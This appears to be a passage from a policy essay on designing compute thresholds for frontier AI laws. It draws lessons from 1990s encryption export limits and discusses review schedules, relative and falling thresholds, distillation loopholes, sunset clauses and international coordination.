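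The government never gave its reasons for the 40-bit limit, so nobody could use those reasons to show that the limit was failing. The 10^26 threshold has a similar problem. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the current legal definitions of a frontier model have no strong technical basis.

A law could state which models it aims to cover, and the regulator could publish the estimates behind the number. Heim and Koessler describe three possible aims, with the ranges that matched them in 2024:

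- Models above the frontier (10^26 to 10^27 operations), which may have abilities nobody has seen before.
- Models at the frontier as well (from 10^25), because some may already show warning signs.
- Models just below the frontier too (from 10^24), as a margin of safety.

Some evidence supports the concern about new abilities. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but arithmetic ability rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations.

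The law's purpose should also influence what it measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests staff numbers or revenue for a law meant to protect small companies, test results for one meant to prevent misuse, and a measure of impact, such as the number of users, for one concerned with large-scale disruption.

One stated aim of California's law is for its definition of a frontier developer to cover those "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). Anthropic's disclosure that models below 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier is therefore a reason to lower the threshold.

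However, a duty to explain a threshold does not guarantee a good explanation. GAO repeatedly found presidents' reasons for raising the computer export limit inadequate, though it could identify the weak reasoning only because presidents had to give reasons. A published method also gives opponents more to attack. The evidence suggests that publication helps expose a bad threshold, but not that it prevents one from being set.

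### Regular review in both directions

The 40-bit limit stayed the same for four years partly because nobody had a duty to change it. Presidents could raise the computer export limit without a new law, and their increases kept it above the performance of most ordinary computers.

An AI law could require a regulator to decide at fixed intervals whether to raise, lower or keep the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, it falls by a factor of nine between reviews two years apart, but by about 1.7 between half-yearly reviews. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months. They also recommend that the regulator consider how well society can defend itself, which the EU AI Act's instructions for revising its threshold don't include.

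The regulator should be able to change what the threshold measures as well as its value, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives pretraining compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong.

California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing). When legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions, they also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly analysis. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the law became weaker after the technology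 industry lobbied.

Companies can lobby an agency too, often with less publicity. A new administration could raise the threshold so high that it covered nobody. The law could reduce these risks by requiring the agency to explain each change publicly and by limiting each one to, say, a factor of ten.

Good evidence shows that a threshold can get stuck at one level without regular review. There is less evidence that review keeps a threshold in line with the danger, because officials revising the computer export limit followed the market and paid much less attention to military uses.

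### Thresholds that move automatically

A formula in the law would leave less to an agency's judgement. It could tie the threshold to the compute used in the largest training run, so that the threshold rises as the leading developers use more, or it could lower the threshold as training methods improve.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how a relative threshold could work. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator would identify the largest existing model. The rule would then cover any model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute.

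Their forecasts suggest this would keep the number of covered models fairly stable. The table shows roughly how many new models each threshold would catch in a year. For the fixed thresholds, each figure is the difference between their median forecasts for one year and the next.

| Threshold | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Over 10^26 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, or above it | 15 | 16 | 15 |

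Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their method reproduced past counts within its margins of error, but those margins are wide. The 2028 forecast for the relative threshold runs from 7 to 35 models. The forecast also relies on public estimates of training compute, and Anthropic has since said that outside estimates for its models were generally too high. A regulator would need confidential reports from developers to identify the largest training run.

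A relative threshold suits a law aimed at the leading models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly describes the 10^26 threshold as a number intended to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems. A law aimed at dangerous abilities instead needs a threshold that falls over time.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. It proposes measuring performance with a broad set of capability tests and leaving a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

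California once considered a threshold that would have fallen automatically. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 that covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. As methods improved, developers would have needed fewer operations to reach that standard. Legislators replaced the wording with a fixed number before the governor vetoed the bill.

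That draft relied on something close to effective compute, a measure that adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using effective compute for now. Researchers disagree about which performance test to use, developers can measure the result only after training, and publishing it could reveal how efficient a company's methods are.

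A falling threshold also covers smaller developers over time. If it starts at 10^26 and falls to a third of its value each year, it reaches 10^24 in just over four years. A training run of that size costs about $4.5 million on today's rented A100 chips. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become infeasible eventually if methods keep improving, for example when one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

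The two formulas soon give very different results. Suppose both start at 3 × 10^25. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the relative threshold reaches 4.8 × 10^26 after two years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the falling threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^24 in the same period, which is 1/144 of the relative threshold.

Given the forecasts, a relative threshold is reasonable if lawmakers want to cover only the leading models. A falling threshold would track the danger better in principle, but efficiency is too hard to measure for a formula to lower the threshold automatically. A regulator could instead use efficiency measurements as evidence in a scheduled review.

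### Several criteria and a power to designate

A law could cover a developer that meets any one of several criteria, such as high training compute, high spending on AI research or a failed capability test. Relying on a single measure can be misleading. The Danish program with the nominal 56-bit key was weaker than its key length suggested, and the hypothetical distilled model is more dangerous than its training compute suggests.

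A law covers fewer models if it adds a criterion with "and", and more if it adds one with "or". SB 1047's final definition of a newly trained model required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. New York's law originally had a $100 million cost condition too, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against basing thresholds on general measures of company size. A small developer such as DeepSeek can build an influential model, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Measuring spending on AI research instead would exclude the huge company but still miss the small developer.

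Officials also need a way to correct mistakes that the criteria do not cover. The European Commission already has such powers, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models that its threshold misses.

The best argument against giving officials a designation power is the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, which named two families of models without a published standard. The appeals court in the Bernstein case objected to similarly broad discretion in encryption licensing. A law could require written reasons, set a deadline and allow appeals, though companies would still lobby for exemptions. The case for using several criteria is strong, but it is much less certain that officials would use a designation power well.

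### Counting fine-tuning and distillation

A threshold based on training compute can miss capabilities that come from fine-tuning or distillation, much as the 40-bit limit missed the stronger encryption that Fortify added to Netscape's browser after export.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because they found that fine-tuning with 14.4 percent improved performance by about 2 percent, a statistically significant gain. They say the regulator should allow for a compute saving of up to tenfold when a model is trained with the help of another. They also suggest allowing for a saving of 20 to 76 percent when a developer enlarges an existing model and continues training it.

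Even with the tenfold correction, the European rule still would not cover the hypothetical distilled model. The correction would raise the model's count from 10^24 to 10^25, but the rule applies only above 10^25.

The 15 percent cutoff also looks too high now, because by Epoch AI's estimate it would probably have excluded the reasoning training that greatly improved OpenAI's o1. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates of savings come from experiments not designed to measure those savings.

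The compute used to run a model is even harder to include in a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the compute-threshold rules it examined imposes a duty based on it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of compute can usually substitute for about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would take this into account, but a developer can't know before release how long customers will run a model.

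Heim and Koessler suggest the simpler correction of leaving a margin of about tenfold for later improvements. A law could also require developers to disclose which larger models their own models had learned from, and let the regulator test the results. There is good evidence that current compute counts miss important sources of ability, but the proposed corrections are too rough to write permanently into law.

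### An end date

Export-grade ciphers outlasted the rules that produced them and left web users open to attack. An AI law could expire after, say, five years unless the legislature renewed it. It could also require companies to remove any technical restrictions they built only to comply.

An expiry date can force a decision, as the two-year limit on the 56-bit export permission did in 1998. California's yearly review has no end date, so it doesn't force one.

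However, an expiry date lets opponents wait for the law to end, and a useful law could lapse because legislators were busy or divided. One decision in 1998 is weak evidence that reporting duties need an end date.

The case is stronger for restrictions built into hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss chips with built-in limits on how many operations they can perform. Companies might keep using those chips for years after the legal threshold changed. The export-grade ciphers show why a law that requires such restrictions should also say how and when to remove them.

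### Agreement with other countries

The Wassenaar limits addressed the problem of foreign companies selling stronger encryption than American ones could, but members can change them only by consensus.

For AI, countries could agree on how to count operations and accept one another's reports, while each kept the power to change its own threshold. That would reduce duplicate work without requiring every government to approve each revision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests creating a strong incentive to take part by letting companies accumulate large numbers of the latest AI chips only if they accept the regulation.

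How much international agreement a law needs depends on what its threshold triggers. Barnett argues that a country that slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint requires international verification. But he says comprehensive monitoring of training may not directly apply to rules based mainly on reporting or legal liability. The history of encryption is strong evidence against a ban that only one country enforces, but it gives little reason to delay a national reporting duty.

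### No duty to make products weaker

Export limits made American encryption less secure, which gave foreign banks a reason to avoid it. An AI law could prevent a similar problem by barring regulators from requiring weaker security or offering lighter obligations in exchange for it.

Some people, however, want the law to limit how capable AI becomes. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with tentative proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*. For example, companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their computing to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Another proposal would stop them from using a model for AI research until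 perhaps nine months after it finishes training.

Lifland and colleagues would prefer a limit on total risk, enforced through outside assessors. But they warn that this system would be more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government, because assessing risk is subjective.

The encryption limits are good evidence against making users less secure, but they don't show whether governments should restrict dangerous AI abilities. Short encryption keys exposed customers to thieves, while a model that refuses to help design a virus does no harm to most of its users. A general limit on a model's abilities would be more like an export ban, because developers could lose business to foreign competitors.

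### What flexibility costs developers

In the yearly review required by California's law, the Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them, how complex it is to work that out, and whether outsiders can check the answer (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

The hypothetical start-up would spend about $90 million to train its model on rented A100 chips, so it would want to know its duties before starting. It could work them out from its own plans if the threshold were fixed, but a threshold that changed every three months could alter those duties halfway through a six-month training run. The law could prevent this by applying the threshold in force when training began, although developers might then start early to avoid an expected reduction.

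The combined rule is even less predictable, because the start-up can't be sure before training that its model will pass the capability test. The regulator could at least publish the test and the duties that would apply if the model failed.

Complicated criteria also make it easier for a company to conclude that a law does not apply to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI policy in New York to warn that a rule may fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them. A regulator could give binding answers on request, as the State Department did when companies were unsure which export list covered their products. Those answers would need a deadline to be useful to a start-up planning a training run, and the State Department's licensing decisions had none.
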